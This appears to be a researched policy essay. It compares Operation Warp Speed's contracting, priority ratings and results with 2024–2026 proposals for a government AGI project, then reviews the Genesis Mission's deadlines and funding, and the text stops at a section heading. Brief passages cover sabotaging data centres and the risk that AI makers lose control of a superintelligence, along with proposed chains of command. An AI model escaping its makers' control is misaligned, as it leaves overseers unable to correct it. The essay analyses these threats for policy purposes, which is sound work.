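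The team's strongest legal tool was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its orders first. An official gives a contract a priority rating, and the vaccine company has to pass it on to its suppliers, who pass it on to theirs. A maker of plastic bags must then fill the vaccine order before its ordinary ones without charging extra, and the customers who have to wait can't sue it. In one case the normal wait for bags was 48 weeks and the factories needed them in 12, so a Defense Department expert went to the supplier and had it rearrange production.

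The vaccine contracts had a DO rating, the lower of two priority levels. The higher level is DX, which Gates had obtained for armoured trucks and which a congressional commission later proposed for AI.

Priority ratings determine which orders are filled first, but they don't increase supply. The contractor Catalent had to break an agreement to package a drug for thyroid eye disease so that it could fill vials with Covid-19 vaccine. By early 2021 officials were reporting that the ratings had begun to crowd out other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine, though HHS blamed the shortages mainly on worldwide demand. Bown adds that suppliers who can't raise their prices have less reason to expand. He thinks the government should perhaps have subsidised them directly.

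The worst manufacturing failure was at a Baltimore factory run by the contractor Emergent BioSolutions. Warp Speed had spread its risk across six vaccines but placed two of them, Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's, in this factory. Poor practices shut it for four months in 2021, and about 300 million doses were destroyed because they were contaminated or had expired.

### Doses, deadlines and deaths

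The best-known target was 300 million doses by January 2021, according to the U.S. Army's *Operation Warp Speed on track for end-of-year vaccine delivery*. On its website, however, HHS promised only "initial doses" by January, and another official statement, quoted in *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States*, gave the programme until mid-2021 to reach 300 million. Under their contracts, Pfizer and Moderna were due to deliver only 55 million doses between them by the end of 2020.

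The vaccines worked better than almost anyone had expected. Pfizer had planned its trial assuming its vaccine would prevent 60% of cases, and both mRNA vaccines prevented about 95%. Production was slower, with companies releasing 63.7 million doses by 31 January, about a fifth of the 300 million target, and 226 million by 29 March. Federal counts of doses delivered passed 300 million around the end of April, three months after the deadline in the Army's version of the target but two months before the deadline in the most lenient version.

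Pfizer accounted for much of the early shortfall. NPR's *The U.S. Paid Billions To Get Enough COVID Vaccines Last Fall* (2021) found that the company had delivered 16 million doses by the end of December, when its contract called for 40 million. The contract did not let the government station staff in Pfizer's factories, though Pfizer said officials visited its Michigan vaccine plant three times between July and December. Pfizer also turned down a priority rating in July, then requested and received one in December. Azar's deputy chief of staff, Paul Mango, accused the company of concealing its problems. Pfizer replied that it had told officials everything and that the contract described its delivery dates as "estimated". Slaoui wished the company had been more open but regarded delays as normal for a new vaccine.

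Both sides have a point. Pfizer had taken the financial risk, so it owed the government less information, but Perna's staff were planning deliveries around numbers they could not check. In December more than ten states learned they would get far fewer doses than expected, and Perna publicly took the blame.

Vaccinating people was harder than the planners had expected. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December and reached about 3 million. Warp Speed left vaccination to the states, many of whose health departments were already overwhelmed. Before vaccinations began, federal health officials had made about $340 million available to help states prepare, less than 3% of the $13 billion the government had committed to vaccines by the end of the year. GAO found that local health departments often did not know how many doses were coming, or when. About 243,000 Americans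 died of Covid-19 from December to February. Faster deliveries would probably have saved some of them, especially in nursing homes, but it isn't clear that the states could have used all 55 million doses if they had arrived on time.

Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved vary widely. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, estimated in 2022 that vaccination had prevented 3.2 million American deaths in two years. In 2025 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and his colleagues estimated that it had saved about 2.5 million lives worldwide by late 2024. Their figure is lower partly because they assumed that the virus was less deadly and the vaccines less protective. Both estimates compare the actual outcome with a world that had no vaccine, so neither measures what Warp Speed itself achieved.

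### How much was Warp Speed's doing?

Pfizer is the main difficulty with crediting the government for the vaccines. It took no Warp Speed money for research, although its partner BioNTech received several hundred million euros from European governments, and it would probably have finished its trial at about the same time without the program. But Nocera and McLean argue that even Pfizer needed a guaranteed market before investing so much. Slaoui also used the advance purchase as leverage to get Pfizer to run a trial that scientists could compare with those of the other vaccines.

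The case for Warp Speed is stronger with Moderna, which had never brought a product to market and received almost $1 billion for development and trials in 2020. It is strongest for the supply of doses in early 2021. The European Union had also ordered vaccines in advance but did less to expand factories, and vaccines became widely available there months later than in the United States. But European plants overtook total American output in May 2021 and made 2.5 billion doses by the end of the year, compared with 1 billion in the United States.

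Purchasing could not have worked so quickly without earlier research. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania found how to alter mRNA so that it did not set off a harmful immune reaction. Another problem was that the coronavirus spike is unstable and changes shape when the virus infects a cell. While working on MERS, a related disease, scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and several universities had learned to hold the spike in the shape that antibodies need to recognise.

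Moderna and NIH therefore settled on a vaccine design two days after China published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that the first volunteer received the vaccine 63 days later. That was two months before Trump announced Warp Speed. Arthur Levinson, a former head of the biotechnology company Genentech, told Azar that his problems were execution and manufacturing, not discovery. By contrast, scientists have been trying to make an HIV vaccine since the 1980s, and an order for 100 million doses in 2020 would almost certainly have produced none by December.

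Warp Speed had most of the other features of the Manhattan Project. Its product was well defined, because the FDA had said a vaccine must prevent at least half of cases. The government was the only American customer and gave the doses away, so patients did not have to consider the price. Money was rarely the constraint, and Slaoui funded several approaches at once. Leadership differed most, because two men were in charge under two departments, but they divided the work much as Groves and Oppenheimer had.

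The clear exception was secrecy, since Trump launched the programme in the Rose Garden with reporters present. This is good evidence against Wellerstein's claim that nobody can order a Manhattan Project in public, at least when the public is frightened enough to want one. Openness had a drawback, because Trump kept suggesting that a vaccine might arrive before the November election. In September the manufacturers promised to wait for proper trial results, and the FDA asked for about two months of safety data, which ruled out authorisation before the vote. But a vaccine, unlike a bomb, needs public trust, which a secret programme could hardly have earned.

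The contracts were much less open. The government routed more than $6 billion through Advanced Technology International, a company that manages defence contracts outside the normal purchasing rules. This was quick and let each company negotiate its own terms, but the contracts left out some of the usual protections for taxpayers. HHS later released several of them with many passages blacked out.

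Officials replied that they had negotiated protections of their own. In every contract except Pfizer's, the government could have another manufacturer make the vaccine if the company abandoned it. That right did not apply if a company raised its price, because officials expected competition to prevent price increases. But three of the six vaccines still lacked authorisation in July 2021. That month, the government agreed to pay Pfizer $4.87 billion for another 200 million doses, or about $24 each, a quarter more than a year earlier.

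Gross and Sampat also complain that contact tracing, patient care and research into how the disease spread had no Warp Speed. They slightly overstate the gap in treatments, because Trump's launch speech promised treatments and diagnostic tests as well as vaccines, and the government bought antibody drugs. *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* describes how Regeneron began a late-stage trial of one such drug in June 2020 and had authorisation by November. Contact tracing and safe schools are better examples of what Warp Speed's method can't do, because they depend on the daily work of local officials and teachers, and the government has no product to order in advance.

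### What was left by 2026

The Biden administration dropped the name Warp Speed on taking office in January 2021 but kept the partnership between the two departments going that year. *Maintaining Warp Speed* (2023) criticises the programme for being temporary, responding only after the threat had appeared, and dealing with a single disease. The programme made little provision for future needs as it turned from research to buying and distributing doses. In 2023 HHS began a $5 billion successor, Project NextGen, to develop longer-lasting vaccines and ones that might block transmission.

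Trump's second administration has turned against mRNA vaccines, the technology that Warp Speed did most to establish. In May 2025 HHS cancelled awards to Moderna worth up to $766 million for vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic influenza. That August the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the department was winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. He said mRNA vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and flu, and moved money towards older methods that use whole, inactivated viruses.

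Kennedy was partly right about infection, since protection against catching Covid-19 faded within months as new variants spread, but protection against severe illness lasted much longer. His argument also leaves out mRNA's main advantage in a pandemic, which is that a manufacturer can target a new virus by changing the genetic sequence and keep most of the production process.

Some of the work has found other funding. In December 2025 CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines against epidemics, agreed to provide up to $54 million for a late-stage trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. The following month Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said that, because of opposition from American officials, the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu, then reversed itself about a week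 later. The 2020 contracts had removed companies' doubt about whether the federal government would want what they made, but companies deciding whether to prepare for the next pandemic face that doubt again.

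## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AGI, 2024 to 2026

Vaccine makers in 2020 wanted a guaranteed customer before they built factories, but AI companies have built without one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), forecasters expect AI investment in the United States to reach nearly $600 billion in 2026. That is roughly sixteen times the inflation-adjusted cost of the atomic bomb.

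Anyone who wants a Manhattan Project for AGI therefore has to explain what the government would add. A commission that advises Congress on China asked for government contracts and priority access to supplies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected the government to take charge of AGI development. The consultancy Gladstone AI studied how to protect such a project from spies and saboteurs. In 2026, several politicians and writers wanted the public to own some or all of the AI companies.

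### Aschenbrenner's joint venture

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024, after he wrote an internal memo criticising its security. That June he published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought a government project was the only sane option.

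He based the forecast partly on the spring of 2020, when American officials went from dismissing Covid-19 to shutting down the country within weeks, and Congress spent more than a tenth of GDP. He expected a similarly sudden response to AI, perhaps after a model helped a novice make a biological weapon, or after officials discovered how thoroughly Chinese spies had penetrated the AI companies.

Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture between the AI companies, the cloud companies and the government, perhaps through defence contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The researchers would not have to become government employees. The companies would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept strict vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips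 and power. Once the danger had passed, companies could sell civilian products based on the work, as Boeing built the 707 airliner after making bombers.

Above all, Aschenbrenner wanted the government to provide a chain of command. He thought superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) would be the most powerful weapon in the world, and that an AI company's chief executive who controlled it could overthrow the government. Constitutions, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the AI companies' special governance arrangements, he wrote, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He also wanted more openness with Congress than Groves had allowed, and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

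This argument has a gap. Officers can block an illegal order by refusing it only if they are needed to carry it out. Aschenbrenner expected AI to have replaced most of the companies' staff by then, which is why he thought a chief executive could seize power without employees' help. A president who commanded the same systems would also need fewer people to cooperate. Aschenbrenner admitted that hardly anyone had worked out what the checks and balances should be, and that he was not confident a government project would be competent.

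### The commission's contracts and DX rating

Five months later the idea gained official backing from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor relations with China. Party leaders in both chambers appoint the commission's 12 members, who can only give advice. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommended, as the first item on its list, that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to win a race to AGI. All 12 members voted for the report.

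The commission proposed that Congress authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also proposed that the defence secretary give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the top priority level.

The recommendation does not mention a director, a laboratory, a budget or secrecy. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong's report for Reuters, says that the commission gave no specific investment plans. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, suggested quicker permits for data centres when Tong asked him how government and companies might work together.

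Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, told Axios in early 2025 that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and said "we sort of left that to the executive branch". He noted that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on contracts with industry. They had, but DuPont built the plutonium plant because Groves had decided that the country needed one, and the government owned the plant. Kuiken proposed similar contracts without an official in Groves's role to decide what to order.

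A DX rating would get data centres their supplies sooner, but it would not by itself increase the supply. Suppose a factory can make 40 large transformers a year and has orders for 20 from data centres and 30 from electricity companies. If the data centres' orders carry a DX rating, they get all 20, and the electricity companies get 20 and wait for the other ten. Robert Gates had used the rating for one kind of armoured truck, whereas an AI "ecosystem" could include chips, servers, cooling equipment, turbines and much of the electricity grid. The more orders carry the rating, the less priority it gives to any one of them. Nor would it determine which of two AI companies got chips first if both had DX-rated orders for them.

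The rating also has little force abroad. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, and many of the electrical parts come from Chinese factories, which an American priority order does not bind.

Critics complained that the commission had offered little evidence that China was racing towards AGI. Kuiken answered that the United States should assume it might be surprised at any time and not wait for its intelligence agencies to report that China was ahead. This is a reasonable argument for watching China closely and for some preparation, but a weaker one for a race, because it would apply equally well if China were doing nothing.

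Congress has not created the programme. *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, a bulletin for importers, noted when the report came out that Congress usually does not enact the commission's recommendations. Congress took a much smaller step in its defence policy act of December 2025, which told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The administration created its Genesis Mission by executive order.

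The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission turned to other subjects. In its *2025 Comprehensive List of Recommendations* (2025), it asked Congress to consider creating one body from the offices that enforce export controls and sanctions, which are now spread across several departments. Kuiken and fellow commissioner Leland Miller argued for that agency in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. In a discussion published in July 2026 as Texas National Security Review's *25 Years of the US-China Commission* (2026), commissioner Randall Schriver gave quantum computing and biotechnology as examples of issues the commission tries to raise early. Kuiken brought up AI while warning that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips.

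### Gladstone's secured project

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI were more concerned with protecting AI than with funding it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and former special forces soldiers. The Harrises concluded that China had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. Because American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies, while Chinese agencies have no such limit, a breakthrough in California might reach the Chinese military before the American military.

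The brothers also toured a large data centre with former special forces soldiers. One of the soldiers described a $20,000 to $30,000 attack that could disable a $2 billion site. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Preventing the attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Other weaknesses would take years to fix. For example, every server has a small controller chip that monitors its temperature and power and keeps running when the server is off. One Taiwanese company makes about 70% of these chips, and the brothers assume that Chinese intelligence is already trying to compromise it.

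Much of this is impossible to check, because the most alarming statements come from unnamed people and the brothers blacked out many passages, including the details of the attack. They had good reason to, but readers have to take the seriousness of the threat partly on trust.

The brothers considered the Department of Energy the most likely home for a project because it already runs supercomputers and handles nuclear secrets. Most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could run AI development day to day. So the department would supervise security, the chain of command and control of the AI, while private companies did the technical work at new, remote sites.

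The money would be divided in a similar way. When the brothers wrote, analysts expected the largest cloud companies to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the US government's discretionary budget. Harris and Harris thought Congress was unlikely to pay for all of that, so they wanted private investors to keep funding AI in return for profits from any models that were safe to sell. The government would pay for security and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund, preferably from appropriations that do not expire at the end of each year. Such appropriations would spare the project annual budget delays but weaken one of Congress's main means of control.

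They concluded that a superintelligence project would use too much electricity to hide, so China would know about it from the start. They also concluded that guards and walls would not be enough, and that the project would need its own operations to delay China's AI work from the first day. Groves had to worry about spies, but he did not have to sabotage a rival to finish the bomb.

Under Gladstone's design, the public would therefore know that the project exists but not what important decisions it makes. The brothers hoped to make up for this with whistleblower protections and an oversight team that talks directly to the researchers, since they had often heard that company executives filter what officials learn. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also assumes direct government control and proposes seven safety features.

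### Public stakes and confiscation

Calls for public ownership grew louder in the spring of 2026, after the AI company Anthropic said its new Mythos model was too powerful to release immediately. The idea already had some support inside AI companies. During a laboratory visit before March 2024, a researcher had quietly urged Jeremie Harris to recommend nationalisation.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont argued that the public should own half of the large AI companies. A Senate bill, S. 4825, would require certain companies to give a 50% stake to a fund run by a seven-member commission. The fund would pay money to the public as it grew, and the government would get votes and seats on the companies' boards. If all shareholders lost the same proportion of their holdings, an investor who owned 10% of a company would be left with about 5%. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies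 or shareholders might challenge the measure's constitutionality.

Senior officials in the Trump administration have also talked to AI companies about taking shares or a portion of profits, but by July 2026 they had released no details. They have recent precedents to choose from:

- The Commerce Department invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel in exchange for shares.
- The chip designers Nvidia and AMD reportedly agreed to share revenue with the government in return for permission to export.
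- The government has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share that gives its holder power over certain major decisions without owning much of the company.

These arrangements differ in how much money they raise and how much control they give the government. A revenue share raises money but gives officials no say over what a company builds. A golden share could let them block a merger or a move abroad while raising almost nothing. A 50% stake with voting rights might give the government effective control, although a board that meets every few weeks is poorly suited to supervising a training run.

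In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs and proposes using the Defense Production Act to take it from them without compensation. Some readers of an earlier version thought he wanted a bailout, because France paid owners heavily when it nationalised companies in the 1980s.

The law is a poor fit for his plan because it gives government orders priority but does not let the government take over the companies that fill them. The act originally included a power to requisition property, with compensation, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Congress could pass a new law, but it could not easily remove the constitutional requirement that the government pay for private property it takes.

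| | Aschenbrenner's joint venture | The commission's contracts | Gladstone's secured project | S. 4825's public stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands | Government officials, some confirmed by the Senate | Left to the executive branch | Energy Department supervises; companies do the technical work | Company managers, with government directors on the board |
| Who owns the models | Left open | Left open | Left open, but investors share profits | Companies, half owned by a public fund |
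| What happens to the companies | They merge their efforts | They receive contracts | They become partners | They gain a large new shareholder |
| What is secret | Research and models | Left open | Models, major decisions, operations against rivals | – |
| What Congress does | Provides trillions of dollars and confirms leaders | Provides money and contracting powers | Provides money that does not expire | Creates the fund |

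Courts have a clear role only in the last of these, where shareholders would know what they had lost and could sue. Someone harmed by a secret project might never learn enough to bring a case.

### Racing, restraint and sabotage

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons to avoid a race. For the sake of argument, it accepts the beliefs of a race's supporters that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive.

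The advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons has not decisively lost. But then China or Russia would see an American project as a threat to its existence and would have good reason to attack it before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The United States could avoid an attack if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, but the case for racing assumes that they do. It could also avoid one by keeping the project secret, but Katzke and Futerman consider secrecy nearly impossible at this scale, and Harris and Harris, who are much more sympathetic to a project, agree. Rivals might also hold back if they thought they could win the race, but in that case the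 United States might lose it.

Winning the race would bring two further dangers. A machine able to defeat a superpower's army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to keep control. If they did keep control, a few people would have more power than American democracy could restrain.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. The table gives made-up scores for how good each outcome is for the United States.

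| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 4 | 1 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, to the United States. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is more than one half, so inspections that make each side more confident that the other will hold back could prevent a race. If winning alone is better than mutual restraint, so that the 3 in the bottom row becomes a 5, the game is the better-known prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is always more than 1 + 3*p*, so no amount of trust would prevent a race. Much of the disagreement is about whether winning a race would be better than not having one.

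Harris and Harris object that *p* is very low. No national security professional they spoke to took seriously the idea of cooperating with China or Russia on superintelligence, and they cite Russia's violations of a missile treaty. They think chips that could secretly report prohibited uses are years away, though they would like a project to help develop them. If they are right about *p*, the United States should race even in a trust dilemma.

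Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This is one of the weaker parts of their case, because the same companies use the same kinds of chips to train their most advanced models and to serve ordinary customers. Gladstone's plan to sell some of a project's models would make the distinction even harder to draw. Inspections are necessary for their proposed way out of a race, but not for their argument that a race is dangerous.

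Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argued that rivals would notice an American Manhattan Project and sabotage it, first by spying and cyberattacks, and if necessary by bombing data centres. It also argued that the threat of sabotage could discourage every country from trying to dominate the others, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation discourages nuclear attack.

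Gladstone's $30,000 attack suggests that sabotage would be easy, at least until companies improve their defences. Harris and Harris argue that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke the same sabotage, so the threat is no reason to leave the work to private companies. A declared national project would probably still attract more sabotage, and sooner, because it would remove any doubt about its purpose.

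It is less clear whether the threat would deter anyone, because nobody has agreed on what point in AI development would justify an attack, and such a point would be harder to identify than a nuclear missile launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) draws on Katzke and Futerman and warns that a race could make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. It also cites critics of the sabotage theory, including David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who set out changes the theory would need before deterrence could work.

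In September 2026, the research organisation RAND proposed spending money now to keep many options open, according to a summary in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has a stake in the outcome. RAND compares seven alternatives, from a verified worldwide halt to American dominance, without choosing among them, and asks what would have to be true for each to make sense. Dominance requires that one country can gain a decisive lead and that the United States can keep it. Aschenbrenner treated it as close to certain that one country could gain such a lead. A government that is less sure has more reason to invest in inspections and defences than to commit everything to a race.

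### State control and the nuclear comparison

Adam Thierer opposes government control of AI whether or not there is an AI race. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, from "soft" versions such as government shareholdings and profit-sharing, and rejects both. He argues that companies in a market discover which ideas work by trying different ones, and that a government that owned part of the industry would start choosing which firms to support and which uses to allow. He would deal with AI's risks through general regulation and broad taxes.

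His argument is strongest against Aschenbrenner's merger, which would leave the country with one main research team and fewer chances to discover that it was wrong. It is weaker against a fund that only collects dividends, and weaker on security, because a company pays the full cost of protecting its models while the whole country shares the benefit. Regulation could address that without a government takeover, but Aschenbrenner doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up if AI began improving itself within months.

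Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, pointed out that advocates had left basic design questions unanswered. Gladstone's study is the most serious attempt to answer them, but its chapter on the chain of command ends with a page of questions. These include how many people must approve a major decision, which decisions count as major, and who checks whether a leader is acting under foreign pressure. Another is what instructions the project should allow, because someone using a superintelligence could ask it for almost anything, while someone launching a nuclear missile has very few choices to make. The brothers insist that officials settle these matters before the system exists, but any government that hurried to start a project after a frightening event would be tempted to leave them until later.

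In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) prefer an open, civilian programme like Apollo that would spread AI through the economy.

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons with nuclear weapons are steering AI policy off course. These comparisons have caught on, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is hard to reconcile with a race. She also points out that a nuclear weapon does its damage when a government uses it, whereas an AI company can release a model to the public and let millions of people decide how to use it.

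She does find one part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, and most Americans are uncomfortable with that. The heads of AI companies also make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. Aschenbrenner started from the same worry and concluded that the government should take charge, but this would move the decisions from several chief executives to a chain of command under one president. Harris and Harris saw this danger and suggested requiring several people to approve major decisions independently. They also proposed barring anyone on the project from using a model alone once it became very persuasive.

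## What the US government has set up: the Genesis Mission and the Super Intelligence Force

On 24 November 2025, a year after the US-China commission asked for a Manhattan Project for AGI, President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But the mission's goal is to apply AI to scientific research, and the order does not tell anyone to build AGI.

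In October 2026 Trump announced a second body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's AI policy. The Force deals directly with the companies trying to build AGI, but Trump's announcement gave it no budget.

### The order and its deadlines

The order put the Energy Department in charge of Genesis. The department runs 17 national laboratories, some of which date from the Manhattan Project, and several of the world's fastest supercomputers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying out the mission. Its director is Darío Gil, Wright's under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies.

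The mission centres on the American Science and Security Platform, which is supposed to connect the laboratories' supercomputers, federal datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories. For example, a scientist who wants an alloy that can survive inside a reactor could log in from her university, ask an AI model to suggest candidates, and simulate them on a government supercomputer. A robotic laboratory would then make and test samples of the best few, and she would give the results back to the model. Versions of each step existed before Genesis, but moving between them could require separate applications, passwords and data formats.

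The department hopes the platform will help double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. There is no agreed way to measure either, and AI could easily double the number of papers without doubling what scientists know.

The order's near-term deadlines were easier to check, at least in principle.

| Deadline | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | Send Kratsios a list of at least 20 scientific challenges | The department published 26 in mid-February; when it sent them to Kratsios is unclear |
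| 22 February (90 days) | Identify computing resources for the mission | No clear public record |
| 24 March (120 days) | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more | No clear public record |
| 22 July (240 days) | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments | No clear public record |
| 21 August (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Probably met |

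Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reported the first list on 13 February, three weeks after the deadline. The department may still have been on time, because the order only required it to submit the list by the deadline, not publish it. Kratsios then had 30 days to review the list and begin work with other agencies on a longer one. The White House announced the wider set of challenges on 22 July.

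The evidence for the last deadline comes from the department's nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026). In May its scientists twice dropped a test vehicle called Aires Tide from 32,000 feet over Utah. NNSA called it the "first tangible demonstration of the platform" and said it had cost a fifteenth as much as traditional manufacturing and taken a seventh of the time. The scientists used 3D printing as well as AI, which they ran on two supercomputers that were operating before Trump signed the order. NNSA did not report how much AI and 3D printing each saved.

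The department first showed the platform to the public in a recorded video at a July summit. *DOE Unveils Genesis Mission Platform Demo at Technology Summit* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a platform where users can reach leading AI models through a single gateway, run simulations, search laboratory data and connect their own tools. Together with Aires Tide, this demonstration is probably enough to meet a deadline that only required the department to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability.

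Wright's first annual report to the president was due on 24 November 2026. That day the department published a summary of the year, *FACT SHEET* (2026), which began with the number of projects launched, the value of companies' pledges and a new supercomputer called Lux at Oak Ridge. These are all resources for research. It's too early to expect many discoveries from projects that the department selected only in July.

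### How much of the money is new

Trump's order set no budget, as Scientific American pointed out at the time. In seven places, the order makes its instructions conditional on available appropriations. Officials have since announced large totals, but those totals cover very different things.

| Amount | Source | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More than $5 billion | About 15 federal agencies | Pledged in July |
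| $2.5 billion | Companies | Pledged, mainly as computing and access to AI models |
| $1.2 billion | White House request for the department's AI and quantum office | Rejected by both chambers |
| Up to $468 million | Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | Not yet law |
| $265 million | Budget law of July 2025 | Provided by Congress |

The largest total comes from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The agencies promised research awards, calls for proposals, datasets and the use of their facilities. The White House did not show how much each agency would contribute, or over how many years. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told lawmakers on the day of the summit that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. Much of the $5 billion is therefore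 probably money that agencies would have spent on research anyway, now directed towards AI.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the Energy Department's own share in mid-2026. The department had awarded $320 million for the platform and was about to award roughly $293 million for work on the challenges. Most of this came from its regular appropriations, including money for work that its Office of Science already supported. The clearest exception was $265 million from the July 2025 law, which Congress passed four months before Genesis existed. That law gave the department $150 million for civilian AI research and NNSA another $115 million. Even if the department put all of that money into these awards, it had to find about $350 million elsewhere in its budget.

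This helps to explain reports that Gil's office was diverting money from other research. Gil disputed those reports in an interview for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Whether he is right depends partly on what counts as diverting. A physicist whose existing grant becomes part of Genesis has lost no funding. But Genesis also held a new competition, and unless the total budget grows, money for the winners leaves less for other projects. The $293 million is less than 4% of the roughly $8 billion that the Office of Science spends each year, and some of the awards run for several years. So any cuts to other fields have probably been small so far, though a few laboratories could still have lost a great deal.

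#### What the companies are giving

In October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia pledged $1 billion over five years, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each, with six smaller pledges making up the rest (Edwards, 2026, *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*). In July, the Department of Energy (2026) had announced more than $800 million from partners. The two announcements probably overlap, since the department put the companies' total at only $2.5 billion in November.

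Credits are worth less than the same amount of cash. Suppose a company charges $3 for an hour of computing that costs it $1 to provide. If it gives away an hour it could not have sold, it can report a $3 contribution while spending only $1. The hour may still be worth $3 to a scientist who would otherwise have bought it. But she can't use it to pay a technician or repair an instrument, and she may come to depend on the company's products.

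Host (2026), in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions*, reports that the companies contribute in the hope of later revenue. Groves paid his contractors to build what he had ordered, whereas Gil relies partly on contractors who supply their products free and hope that the government will become a customer.

#### Congress and the December deadline

For fiscal 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in the Energy Department to support Genesis and build more AI supercomputers. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, November 2026). Senate appropriators instead proposed capping Genesis spending at $467.8 million across three of the department's offices. The cap could protect those offices'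 other research as well as pay for the mission.

The department is operating at 2026 funding levels under the stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Lawmakers returned from their November break with less than two weeks to agree on final figures, and by early December they had not settled the amount for Genesis. Even the full Senate amount would be little more than 1% of the atomic bomb's cost, adjusted for inflation.

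"We are limited by funding," Gil told Wilkinson. He called Genesis a decade-long effort that could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". For months he has been giving members of both parties demonstrations and technical help.

### 297 projects and 33 challenges

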